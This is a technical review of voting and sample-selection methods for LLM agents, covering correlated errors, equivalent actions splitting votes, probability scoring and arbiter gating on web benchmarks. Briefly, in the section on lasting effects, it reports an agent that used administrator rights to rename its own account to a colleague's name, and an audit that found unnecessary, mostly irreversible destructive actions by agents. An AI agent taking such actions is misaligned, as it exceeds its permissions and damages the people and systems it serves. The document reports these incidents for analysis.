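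Their example uses two steps, each with a 50% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, both are right 25% of the time. If the same coin toss decides both, both are right 50% of the time. For two steps with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are right is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two steps are each right 90% of the time, the chance that both are right is 0.81 when they are independent, 0.855 when their correlation is 0.5, and 0.90 when they always succeed or fail together. The average number of errors per run is the same in each case, but with correlation the errors fall in fewer runs, so more runs have none.

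The ALFWorld runs show the same pattern. For the stronger of the two models, multiplying the average accuracies of the first 20 steps predicts that 49.0% of runs would have no wrong step by then, but 62.2% actually had none. Much of this correlation between steps reflects differences between tasks, because easy games tend to produce runs without wrong steps. The correlation between a step being right and all earlier steps being right was 0.079 across all games, but only 0.035 among repeated attempts at the same game.

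The two papers make different comparisons. Lin and colleagues hold the average accuracy of each step fixed and ask how the errors are distributed. Khanal and colleagues describe mistakes that make later mistakes more likely, which lowers the average accuracy. Suppose step 1 is right 90% of the time, and step 2 is right 90% of the time after a right step but only 50% after a wrong one. The average accuracy of step 2 is then 86% instead of 90%.

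This lowers the chance of success only if the agent can repair its mistakes. If both steps must be right, the chance of success is still 0.81, because a run with a wrong first step has already failed. But suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent gets one chance to repair a mistake at each. If it repairs 90% of its mistakes, it gets past each step with probability 0.99 and completes the task with probability 0.82. If mistakes confuse it so that it repairs only half of them, those probabilities fall to 0.95 and 0.36.

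Khanal and colleagues also claim that, at a fixed error rate $\epsilon$ per step, positive correlation makes the chance of failure grow exponentially with the number of steps $T$. This cannot be right, because the chance of at least one error is at most $T\epsilon$.

Their measurements give only weak support for a faster decline. They assume that long tasks take four times as many steps as short ones. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so it should complete $0.758^4$, or 33.0%, of long ones, but it completed 22.2%. However, eight of their ten models did better on long tasks than this calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 84.8% of long tasks against a prediction of 74.5%.

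### Equally good actions and mixed plans

An arithmetic problem has one right answer, but an agent handling a refund might reasonably start by opening the order or checking the policy. Samples that disagree at such a step may all be right, and equivalent actions can split the vote, letting a worse action win.

Voting step by step can also combine parts of different plans. Suppose an agent books a trip on a budget of £500. The flight, hotel and hire car each cost £100 for a basic option and £200 for a better one. Three samples each write a complete plan that stays within the budget:

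| | Flight | Hotel | Hire car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | £200 | £200 | £100 | £500 |
| Sample 2 | £200 | £100 | £200 | £500 |
| Sample 3 | £100 | £200 | £200 | £500 |
| Winner of each vote | £200 | £200 | £200 | £600 |

If an agent samples several plans for a trip and votes on each choice separately, the winning choices can form a plan that no sample proposed. For example, the better option might win every vote by two to one, but the winners together cost £600, which is over budget.

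This happens when a program votes separately on the parts of plans written in advance. If the agent instead votes at each step and books the winner straight away, it can see that £400 has been spent when it samples options for the hire car, and it chooses the basic one. A mixed sequence is harmless when the agent can see the results of earlier winning actions and adjust its later choices, or when the choices do not affect each other, such as the order in which it reads two documents.

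Voting is more likely to do harm when an action makes sense only as part of a plan that is missing from the prompt for later samples. An agent might choose a cheap flight to a remote airport because it intends to hire a car. If the program keeps the winning action in the history but drops the reasoning behind it, the agent may then book a hotel that the traveller cannot reach by public transport. Keeping the written reasoning from one of the winning samples reduces this risk.

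Step-level voting resembles greedy decoding, but over actions instead of tokens. Suppose 60% of runs start with action A and then split evenly between three continuations, while 40% start with action B and all continue in the same way. The most common complete run starts with B, but a vote at the first step usually picks A and leads to a sequence that only 20% of runs would follow. Over many steps, voting may produce a sequence that almost no run would follow. If the winning action at each of 20 steps has a 60% share, about one run in 27,000 would take exactly that path. In many tasks this does not matter, because most of the alternatives differ only in order or detail.

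### Actions with lasting effects

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which a program can only partly restore. Reading a file or querying a database changes nothing. Some actions can be undone exactly, and others have no acceptable remedy.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which had administrator rights, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's files and memory would have left the account with the wrong name.

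Restoring an agent can also cause new damage, because the agent may repeat a payment that has already gone through. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching an identifier to each request, so that the receiving system can ignore repeats. A restored agent writes the request again and may word it differently, so an identifier based on the first version may not match the second.

Such effects can occur even in runs that appear to succeed. Rahman and colleagues audited runs, some of which had solved their tasks, and found 65 unsafe actions. Most of these actions destroyed files, data or databases. None was necessary, and 75% were irreversible.

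To compare complete runs, a program needs copies of the environment. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) explains that each copy must have a separate view of the files and running programs, since two runs may edit the same file. Making copies can also be slow. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) explains that if agents must relaunch an interactive tool, such as a debugger, to return to an earlier point, they either explore fewer alternatives or use much more time and memory. *DeltaBox* (2026) reduces the delay by saving the state of the agent's computer while the agent waits for the model to reply. It can restore a saved state in milliseconds, or start several copies from it.

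Remote services are harder to copy. *Planarian* (2026) can undo an agent's changes to a remote service, but it can run isolated branches side by side only if the service supports them. A test copy of a shop's database might support them, but a customer's inbox does not. Trying several actions from the same state is also difficult with a real robot, which usually cannot return to that state. For this reason, *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) tries every candidate action from the same starting state mainly to estimate the best result that selection could achieve.

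### Where to place the vote

A program can vote on proposed actions before executing one, on the results of complete runs, or on samples that branch off late in a single run. The table compares these options for a 20-step task with five samples, where one ordinary run would take 20 model calls.

| What the samples are | What the vote needs | Mistakes it can correct | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
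| Proposed actions at every step | A way to recognise equivalent actions | Those that only a minority of samples make at a step | 100 |
| Complete runs | Five copies of the environment and results that a program can compare | Those at any step, if the right result is the most common | 100 |
| Branches from step 18 onwards | Copies of the environment at step 18, or remaining steps that change nothing | Only those made from step 18 onwards | 32 |

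Lin and colleagues point out that taking $k$ samples at each of $T$ steps requires about $k \times T$ model calls, or about 100 calls for five samples at each of 20 steps. Five complete runs need the same number of calls, but the agent also has to execute about 100 actions instead of 20. Stopping a vote once its result is settled would save some calls at easy steps.

Voting on proposed actions before executing them needs no copy of the environment, because the program executes only the winning action. This can stop a careless deletion or a payment to the wrong person, unless most samples propose the same mistake. It cannot correct a flawed plan if each action looks sensible on its own and most samples propose it.

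A vote on complete runs can correct an early mistake, because other runs may not have made it. But a complete run is much less likely to be right than a single step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gives the probability that a sample covering $m$ steps is right as $p^m$, where $p$ is the probability that each step is right. In the 20-step example, each run succeeds 36% of the time. A vote over five runs finds the right result 59% of the time if no two wrong runs end in the same way, and 25% of the time if all wrong runs end in the same way.

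Wrong runs often end in the same way. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that voting across complete runs gains only 0 to 2 points, and attributes this to early wrong actions that commit the agent to a wrong path. Voting also cannot repair a run that went wrong. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as a general limit of methods that sample complete attempts.

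The program must also have results it can count. On τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) takes a majority vote over whether each run passed the benchmark's own check. A deployed agent has no such check, so a program would have to compare the final state of each run's copy of the database.

*RCAgent* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of branching late in a run. Its agent read logs, database records and code to find out why data-processing jobs on Alibaba Cloud had failed, then reported a cause and a solution. For privacy, it ran on Vicuna-13B, a small model that the company could host itself.

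Sampling complete runs would have taken a lot of compute, because some steps called the model again to analyse long logs or code. Random sampling from the first step also made this model unreliable. The agent passed 70.19% of its runs within a limit of 15 steps, and 44.80% of its actions were invalid, compared with 99.38% and 7.93% with greedy decoding.

The agent therefore used greedy decoding until it was about to report its findings. The program then sampled ten continuations from that point, each of which could include further actions before the report. All ten shared the earlier steps, which saved computation and gave the model a record of valid actions to follow. Since the agent's tools only looked up and analysed information, the branches could not interfere with each other and needed no copies of the environment.

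The reports were free text, so the program could not count identical answers. It either chose the report closest in meaning to the average or asked the model to combine all ten, and combining them worked better. On a test set of 161 failed jobs, GPT-4 graded the agent's explanations of the cause out of 10. The average grade was 5.22 for a single report, 5.38 when the samples had to report immediately, and 5.47 when they could take further actions first. Engineers who judged the agent's work on live failures rated its helpfulness at 2.47 out of 5 for single reports and 2.92 for combined ones. These gains are modest, and they are not evidence for majority voting itself, because the model combined the reports instead of voting on them.

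Late branching is weak because most serious mistakes happen before the samples branch off, so all the samples inherit them. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the fault that led to failure appeared at a median of 18% of the way through. In the ALFWorld runs, the first wrong step came on average 35% of the way through for one model and 20% for the other.

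Branching from an earlier point would not always help either. In an analysis by Wang, Wen and colleagues, a language model judged that restoring the agent to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, it judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. No human checked how consistent these judgements were.

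## Counting votes when many different actions are acceptable

A program can count votes only if it can tell which samples propose the same action. An agent's actions are harder to compare than arithmetic answers because two actions can look different but have the same effect.

### How equivalent actions split the vote

Shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer's operating system, illustrate the problem because two differently written commands can do the same thing. For example, `ls -ltr` and `ls -trl` both print a detailed list of the files in a folder, with the newest last. The command `ls` lists the files, and the letters after it can come in any order: `l` adds details, `t` puts the newest file first, and `r` reverses the order.

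Suppose a user asks for that list, and an agent's five samples are `ls -ltr`, `ls -trl`, `ls -lrt`, `ls -lt` and `ls -lt`. The first three are right, but a program that compares the exact text gives each of them one vote. This vote splitting lets the wrong command, `ls -lt`, which puts the newest file first, win with two votes.

Taking more samples can make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose a single sample is a correct command 60% of the time, split evenly among the six possible orders of the three letters. It is `ls -lt`, which is wrong, 20% of the time, and the remaining samples are spread thinly over other commands. The vote compares strings of text, and each correct string has a share of only 10%, so a very large vote almost always picks `ls -lt`.

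Exact matching often finds no clear winner. In *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) asked a model to turn requests, such as finding the files that changed in the last hour, into commands for Bash, a widely used shell. With five samples per request, exact matching gave no single majority action 86% of the time. If all five commands differ, choosing one of them is the same as taking one sample, so voting helped little. Voting with five samples succeeded on 28.0% of requests, compared with 27.1% for a single sample.

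Merging equivalent wordings combines votes for the same action, but it does not help when the samples propose different acceptable actions, such as three products that each suit the customer. A bad action can still win if the acceptable ones split the remaining votes.

### Which part of a tool call varies

Most agents act through tool calls, which consist of a tool's name and its arguments, such as `send_email` with a recipient, a subject and a body. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured which of these parts change when an agent repeats a task. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1.0, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input.

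To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the fewest changes that would turn one list of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. This similarity score averaged 0.87. For arguments, Yagubyan compared the two calls at each step, dividing the number of arguments they shared by the number of distinct arguments across both. This score averaged 0.69. The models mostly chose the same tools in the same order and differed more in the arguments they passed. Some of the gap between the scores arises because two calls to different tools count as sharing no arguments.

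When an agent's tool sequences were at least 0.90 similar, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were less similar. Variation in arguments showed no clear relationship with correctness. Yagubyan concludes that it is harmless, but that result follows partly from how the runs were scored. An email to Alice passes if the address begins with "alice@" and the body mentions 3pm, so differences in the rest of the wording can't count as failures. A wrong payment amount, by contrast, would matter a great deal.

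These results suggest that exact matching splits many votes over harmless differences in free text. One response is to compare only the tools. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) describes scores that do this across repeated runs to estimate how uncertain an agent is. A program that has to execute an action also needs the arguments, but it could vote on the tool first and then choose the arguments. Suppose three samples search a website with three different queries, and two go back to the previous page. Exact matching picks going back, which gets two votes while each search gets one. A vote on the tool alone picks searching by three to two, and the program then has to choose only among the queries.

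### Comparing the text or the results

The simplest remedy for vote splitting is to standardize the text of the actions before comparing them. In *Don't Overthink It*, Sethi (2026) put proposed actions into lower case, removed punctuation and evened out the spaces, then took a vote at each step. The agent had to move objects around a simulated house, and the prompt listed every valid action at each step for the model to copy, so vote splitting was unlikely to be a problem. Even so, the agent completed 36.7% of its 30 tasks whether it used one greedy output per step or voted over four or eight samples. Sethi attributes this to the small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, which struggled with the tasks however many samples it produced.

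Tidying up works less well on text that the model composes itself, as Sethi acknowledges for long outputs. In the shell, for example, the equivalent commands `ls -ltr` and `ls -trl` still differ after these changes because their letters are in a different order. But `ls -r` and `ls -R` become identical, although `-r` reverses the list and `-R` adds the contents of every subfolder.

For code, a program can run the candidates and group those that give the same output. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen et al., 2023) used this as a baseline on a set of database queries. Greedy decoding was right on 42.4% of them, compared with 45.6% for a vote over the execution results of eight samples. An agent can do the same with commands that only read information. If a command changes something, the program must run it in a copy of the environment and compare what changed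 as well as what it printed. Commands that delete files usually print nothing, so two of them can give the same output after deleting different files.

### Asking a model to group the actions

A language model can judge whether two actions mean the same thing. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) used one for this in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, where the agent browsed websites with eight tools, such as clicking and typing. A program first checked that candidate actions used the same tool on the same part of the page. The model then grouped only the candidates that contained free text (typed entries, search queries and final answers). It could merge "N/A" with "Not found", but it was prompted to keep "apple store" apart from "apple id login", and to keep candidates separate when unsure.

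Lee and colleagues tested the effect on GoBrowse, a set of 341 fairly easy web tasks that take four to six steps on average:

| Samples per step | Success without grouping | Success with grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 83.3% | 84.5% |
| 16 | 81.8% | 82.1% |
| 32 | 80.1% | not reported |

Without grouping, success fell as the number of samples grew, as it would if equivalent actions split the vote. In their discussion, Lee and colleagues write that grouping raised success from 80.1% to 84.5% at eight samples, but in their table 80.1% is the result for 32 samples without grouping. The gain from grouping was 1.2 percentage points, or four tasks, at eight samples and 0.3 points, or one task, at 16 samples.

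Those gains are smaller than the variation between experiments. In separate GoBrowse tests, which averaged three runs, the agent with one sample per step scored 86.9%, 3.6 points above the 83.3% in the table. Grouping can't affect a vote with only one sample, so something else caused that difference. In the same tests, votes over 5, 10 and 20 samples scored 87.8%, 88.0% and 87.8%.

Grouping also did not stop the decline. With 16 samples the agent did worse than with eight, and slightly worse than with one. Lee and colleagues also tested an agent that writes a plan before it acts. Grouping added 1.1 points when this agent sampled four plans with two actions each, and nothing when it sampled two plans with four actions each. Vote splitting is a real problem, but these results do not show that it explains most of the fall in success. Mistakes shared across samples could produce the same pattern,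 because a larger vote more reliably picks the model's most likely action, even when that action is wrong.

*D-Mem* (You, Yuan and Cai, 2026) reports a similarly small gain for a model answering questions about long conversations. A model judge checked whether at least two of three answers meant the same thing. If they did, the system accepted one of the matching answers. Otherwise, it reread the whole conversation. This method scored 51.3 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, compared with 51.2 for a single answer, and used about three times as many tokens.

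### Choosing the most consistent output

Chen and colleagues went further and removed the counting. In universal self-consistency, the program puts all the samples into one prompt and asks the model to reply with the number of the most consistent one "based on majority consensus". This works on free text, even when no two samples match. If a question asks for a list of names, for instance, the model can choose the list whose names appear most often in the others.

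With eight samples from Google's PaLM 2-L, universal self-consistency scored 90.2% on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, which have definite answers. This was almost as good as ordinary voting, which scored 90.4%, and better than greedy decoding, which scored 85.7%. With the same model, it also raised the share of truthful answers to a set of misleading questions from 62.1% to 67.7%. On the database queries, with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, it scored 45.5%, about the same as voting on execution results, without running any code.

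With 16 samples, however, the method's accuracy on GSM8K fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model handled the longer prompt less well and did not count perfectly. The method also gives no vote count, so a program can't use the closeness of the vote to decide when to stop sampling early or ask for help.

Later work suggests that models are not always good at finding the consensus. In two examples of the method in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), the model compared the answers step by step on a maths problem but went straight to a choice on a programming problem.

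*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) reports how often the chosen output belonged to the largest group of matching answers. With ten outputs from LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, a random choice belonged to that group 74.9% of the time and the model's own choice 79.1% of the time. With the larger LLaMA 3.3 70B, the figures were 86.2% and 90.1%.

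Oh and Lee's alternative uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They add six special tokens to the end of each output and average the model's internal representation of them to get its embedding. In advance, they train these tokens so that outputs with the same final answer get similar embeddings. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between outputs $i$ and $j$, each output gets the score

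$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(S_{ij}/0.5)$$

and the highest score wins. The exponential gives close matches much more weight than distant ones, so the winner tends to come from the middle of a large group instead of from between two groups.

With the smaller model, this method chose an output from the largest group 93.0% of the time. On tasks with short answers, it was about as accurate as ordinary voting (72.3% versus 72.2%), while universal self-consistency scored 67.7%. It added at most 0.9% to the running time, compared with 7.4% to 18.2% for universal self-consistency. On longer outputs, such as code and summaries, its advantage over universal self-consistency was under one point for all three models.

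None of those tasks involved an agent's actions. Two refund calls that differ only in the amount, £20 or £200, are nearly identical text, and an embedding trained on answers to questions may not distinguish them. The method also needs the model's internal representations, which companies that sell access to closed models do not normally provide.

### Scoring actions by their probability

Wang, Prasad and colleagues avoid matching altogether. Their method, Soft Self-Consistency, samples $k$ actions, gives each one a score based on the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, and executes the action with the highest score. If the tokens of an action have probabilities $P_1, \dots, P_n$, the score is one of

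$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i, \qquad \min_i P_i, \qquad \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i\right)^{1/n}$$

An action can be scored by the mean, the minimum or the length-adjusted product of its token probabilities, and these scores can rank actions differently. Suppose one action has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another has three tokens with probabilities of 0.6 each. The first action has the higher mean (0.70 to 0.60) and the higher adjusted product (0.62 to 0.60), but the second has the higher minimum (0.60 to 0.30).

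Wang, Prasad and colleagues chose the formula for each task by testing on a small set of examples. They used the mean for Bash and ALFWorld, the simulated household, and the minimum for WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products. On the WebShop examples, the minimum succeeded 33.0% of the time, compared with 22.0% for ordinary voting and 16.7% for the adjusted product.

The adaptive version draws one sample at a time and stops when the sum of each sample's minimum token probability reaches a threshold. With the WebShop threshold of 3.0, it would stop after five samples if each had a minimum of 0.6, and after ten if each had a minimum of 0.3. It doesn't check whether the samples agree, so it also stops early when the model generates five different actions with high token probabilities.

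The main experiments used CodeLlama-34B, an open-weight model from Meta. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three seeds (repeats with different random draws), with the standard deviation across seeds:

| Method | Samples | Bash | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 27.1 ± 1.7 | 16.0 ± 4.0 | 18.7 ± 2.1 |
| Ordinary voting | 10 | 28.7 ± 3.1 | 18.0 ± 5.3 | 20.5 ± 2.9 |
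| Soft Self-Consistency | 5 | 28.2 ± 3.7 | 24.0 ± 2.0 | 22.7 ± 2.5 |
| Soft Self-Consistency | 10 | 30.0 ± 2.4 | 24.6 ± 4.2 | 25.2 ± 3.2 |
| Adaptive Soft Self-Consistency | 5.0 to 5.9 on average | 30.0 ± 2.7 | 23.3 ± 2.3 | 23.9 ± 2.9 |

With ten samples, Soft Self-Consistency beat ordinary voting by 1.3 points on Bash, 6.6 on WebShop and 4.7 on ALFWorld. Results vary too much between seeds to establish any one of these gains. The standard errors of the differences are about 2.3, 3.9 and 2.5 points, so no gain is twice its standard error. WebShop had only 50 queries, so 6.6 points is about three queries per seed. The paper's appendix gives the temperature for its "greedy decoding" baseline as 0.7, which would make that baseline a single random sample.

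Another problem with the WebShop comparison is that some of Soft Self-Consistency's gain may come from extra sampling when selecting a product's options, and not from its scoring. Ordinary voting chose the most common product, then made one attempt to select its colour, size and other options, and often ended up with the defaults. Soft Self-Consistency also compared several attempts at selecting the options. In one example, both methods could find the right hair extensions, but the default colour was pink and the customer needed brown. Each attempt ends with a definite set of options, so a program could have voted on those too.

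Only the ALFWorld test involved a vote at every step. Bash tasks took a single command, and the WebShop agent chose among products found by complete searches. The evidence that soft scoring helps with long sequences of actions therefore comes from 134 household tasks and a model that completed at most about a quarter of them.

### What probability scores reward

Voting favours actions that many samples propose, whereas Soft Self-Consistency picks the highest-scoring sample, regardless of how many others agree with it. When nine samples propose checking the refund policy and one proposes paying the customer, the agent pays the customer if that one sample's tokens have the highest score. This is useful when the good actions are all different, because none of them needs a second vote. But a single wrong action with a high score can also be picked, and every extra sample is another chance to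 draw one.

The score also depends on how the action is written, because multiplying the token probabilities without adjusting for length penalises long actions. Five tokens with probability 0.95 each give a score of 0.77, and twenty give 0.36. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports that such products were "nearly useless" for estimating confidence on harder agent tasks, because longer actions almost always scored close to zero.

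Taking the mean token probability avoids penalizing longer actions, but it can hide the token that matters. Suppose a refund call has 20 tokens, of which 19 are names and punctuation with probability 0.99 and one is an uncertain amount with probability 0.3. Its mean is 0.96, which is higher than the mean of a three-token action whose tokens all have probability 0.9.

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured certainty in five recent open-weight models. It was higher on average for punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits than for ordinary words, and higher for the later pieces of a word than for the first. An action can therefore score well partly because its text is more predictable.

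Zhou and colleagues also tested how well certainty predicts correctness, using competition maths and science questions. They distinguished between telling which questions a model is likely to get right and telling right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers one question correctly nine times out of ten and gives every answer a certainty score of 1. It answers another correctly once in ten and gives every answer a score of 0. The scores identify the question the model is more likely to get right, but they can't separate right from wrong answers to either question.

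For all five models and all four measures of certainty, the scores were better at distinguishing between questions than between answers. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, they were close to chance at distinguishing between answers. Soft Self-Consistency depends on this ability because it must choose between samples for the same step.

Adding probabilities to voting can still help. Zhou and colleagues used the model's certainty early in a response to decide how many samples a question needed, and its certainty near the end to weight the votes. This scored 79.54%, compared with 78.71% for a plain majority vote over 256 responses, and generated 82.4% fewer tokens. The gains from weighting depended on the model, which fits Althoubi's finding that weighted votes rarely changed the answer.

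Lee and colleagues tested a related method, DeepConf, on web agents that ran on the larger GPT-OSS-120B. DeepConf uses token probabilities to filter the samples and weight their votes. On GoBrowse, its best version scored 90.3% with 20 samples per step, compared with 87.8% for ordinary voting, but the other two versions scored 88.1% and 88.2%. On WebArena-Lite, a harder set of 165 tasks, the best version gained 0.6 points with ten samples, or one task. DeepConf still takes a vote, so these tests do not show how Soft Self-Consistency would perform with a stronger model.

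### What a wrong merge costs

Every method that groups actions can merge two that differ, and the program can then execute something that hardly any sample proposed. Failing to merge two equivalent actions splits their votes, and at worst a less popular action wins.

Suppose an agent handling a refund samples five actions for one step: two pay £20, one pays £200 and two ask the customer to confirm. If a program treats all three payments as the same action, paying wins by three votes to two. If it then picks one of the three payments at random, it pays £200 one time in three. Voting again within the winning group would pick £20, but the customer would still get no chance to confirm. If the program counted the two amounts separately, paying £20 and asking the customer to confirm would tie at two votes each, which would be a reason to draw more samples or ask the customer.

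A wrong merge also makes the samples seem to agree more than they do, which is dangerous if the program acts without checking whenever agreement is high. Lee and colleagues' instruction to keep doubtful cases separate is therefore sensible for actions that are hard to undo. A program can group search queries more freely, because a wrong merge there does little more than waste a step.

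## Voting at every step of web tasks, and what to do when votes are split

In February 2026 Lee and colleagues published a detailed test of step-level voting on web tasks. Their agent runs on GPT-OSS-120B. At each step the model receives the task, its own earlier reasoning and actions, and the current web page's code, with every element numbered. It reasons in writing and then calls one of eight tools: click, type text, hover, scroll, choose from a dropdown menu, search, go back, or exit with a final answer. If a call is invalid, for example because it names an element not on the page, the model receives an error message and can try again up to five times.

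A program takes a vote over $N$ candidate actions at every step, after grouping the equivalent ones.

The main benchmark was WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on working copies of an online shop, its administration pages, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a map. A run takes about 8 to 12 steps, and a program checks the result.

### What more samples achieved

| Samples per step | Success on WebArena-Lite |
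|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 40.2% |
| 5 | 42.8% |
| 10 | 43.2% |
| 20 | 43.0% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the first five samples. Twenty samples used about 19 times as many tokens as one. (An appendix gives 43.8% for 20 samples, which would still be a gain of only one point over five.)

Voting raised the success rate from 38.8% to 43.2%, far less than the compounding formula would predict if samples made their mistakes independently. If a run has ten steps and fails at the first wrong one, these rates mean that each step is right 91.0% of the time without voting and 91.9% with it, so voting removed only about a tenth of the errors. With independent samples that are each right 91.0% of the time, a vote over ten would almost never fail.

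This is partly because all ten samples proposed the same action on about 40% of steps, so voting could not correct any mistakes there. On roughly half of the steps, the votes were widely spread, and the most common action was not reliably the right one.

### Why success fell on live websites

On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites, success fell from 22.6% to 15.1% as the number of samples grew. Lee and colleagues conjecture that vote splitting caused the fall. But their program had already grouped equivalent actions before counting votes, so splitting could have caused the fall only through equivalent actions that the grouping missed. Grouping had also changed success by only about a point on GoBrowse, their easier benchmark.

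Some votes probably split between equivalent actions, because the program counted clicks on two different elements of a page as different actions. For example, a shop may link to its returns page from both the menu and the footer, and clicks on the two links would split the vote even though both lead to the same page.

Mistakes shared across samples would explain the fall equally well. An agent that succeeds on about a fifth of tasks must often favour a wrong action. Voting tends to select that action, whereas a single sample sometimes picks a different one that happens to be right.

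Voting may also favour generic actions over specific ones. Suppose four of ten samples propose scrolling down and the other six each propose clicking a different link. Scrolling wins, although most samples propose a click. Grouping equivalent actions cannot prevent this because the six links are different. If the votes split the same way on the next screen, the agent scrolls again. An agent that takes one sample per step would have a 60% chance of clicking a link at each of these steps.

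Agents do get stuck in this way. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed 102 failed runs of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found frequent scrolling loops, along with unfinished exploration and premature answers. That agent did not use voting, so the review shows only that the tendency to get stuck exists, not that voting amplifies it.

DeepConf, which weights votes by token probabilities, also did worse with more samples on Online-Mind2Web. As the number of samples per step rose from three to ten, the scores of its three versions fell from 24.7% to 20.0%, from 22.3% to 18.7% and from 23.0% to 18.3%. DeepConf still takes a vote, so its decline fits all of these explanations. The vote counts could help distinguish between them. Wrong actions should have won with small shares of the vote if vote splitting caused the decline, and with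 large shares if shared mistakes did.

### Replacing the count with an arbiter

When the votes are split, a program can ask the model to choose an action instead of counting votes. Lee and colleagues use the term "arbiter" for this extra model call. The arbiter receives the user's goal, the earlier actions, the current page and the list of distinct candidates. Its instructions are to prefer actions that make concrete progress, to avoid repeating what has failed and to check that the action is possible on the page. It then writes its reasoning, the number of its chosen candidate and its confidence. It can choose an action that only one sample proposed if that action suits the page best.

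Using the arbiter at every step with ten candidates gave 44.0% success on WebArena-Lite, compared with 43.2% for the vote, a difference of about one task. Extra arbiter calls did not consistently help. Across 16 combinations of 3 to 20 candidates and 1 to 20 arbiter calls, success ranged from 41.2% to 45.7%, and both extremes came from settings with three candidates. A method in which the model repeatedly combines candidates into new ones scored between 41.0% and 43.6% with up to 80 calls per step.

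Lee and colleagues argue that this flat average hides the fact that the arbiter helps on some steps and hurts on others. They grouped tasks by the average spread of their votes, then compared how often only the arbiter succeeded with how often only the vote did. The arbiter was 4.4 points behind in the group with the least disagreement and 4.1 to 5.6 points ahead in the other three.

One failed run shows how the loss can happen. The task was to buy the highest-rated meat substitute in an online grocery shop. Nine of ten samples correctly proposed scrolling down, since the category was further down the page. The arbiter judged scrolling "too generic" and clicked on "Pantry Staples", which led to the wrong category. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) reports the same trade-off for single answers, where a judge model recovered correct answers that had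 been outvoted but did worse than the vote when most samples were correct.

### Do overrides cause failures, or do hard tasks cause both?

To measure the harm, Lee and colleagues looked for runs in which the arbiter overruled a strong majority (a margin above 0.7). The success rate was 46.9% in runs without such an override and 35.0% in runs with at least one. It was 36.6% with exactly one override and 29.6% with two or more. Taken at face value, these results mean that each override lowers the agent's chance of success.

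Harder tasks could produce the same pattern. They tend to take more steps, which gives the arbiter more chances to overrule a majority, and they fail more often whatever the arbiter does. Failing may also make a run longer.

Harmless overrides could produce success rates very close to the measured ones because failed runs are longer. Suppose the arbiter overrules a strong majority at 3% of steps and this never affects the outcome. Suppose also that 44% of runs succeed, with successful runs taking 8 steps and failed runs taking 12. Then 47% of runs without an override would succeed, compared with 37% of runs with one override and 27% of runs with two or more.

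The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Lee and colleagues report a probability of 0.026 that chance alone would produce a gap this large, but their test treats the 495 runs as independent. The runs are three attempts at each of 165 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Judging from the published percentages, the group with two or more overrides also contains only about 27 runs.

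The results by level of disagreement are better evidence because they compare the arbiter with the vote on the same tasks. But they come without margins of error, and each gain or loss is only a few points. A direct test would run the agent twice from the state where each override happened, once with the majority's action and once with the arbiter's. This is possible because WebArena-Lite runs on copies of websites.

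### The gating rule

Lee and colleagues' own method, Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling (CATTS), calls the arbiter only when the vote is contested. At each step it samples $N$ actions, groups them and calculates the share of votes $p(a)$ for each distinct action $a$. From these shares it computes one of two measures of disagreement.

The entropy measures how widely the votes are spread:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

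The first measure is zero when all the samples agree, and it grows as the votes spread over more actions. The second is $1-\Delta$, where the margin $\Delta$ is the gap between the vote shares of the two leading actions, because a larger margin means less disagreement. If the chosen measure is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the program executes the winner of the vote. Otherwise, it calls the arbiter.

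With ten samples and a threshold of 0.5, the rule treats a clear vote and a split one as follows:

| Votes | Entropy $H$ | Margin $\Delta$ | $1-\Delta$ | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Executes the winner |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Calls the arbiter |

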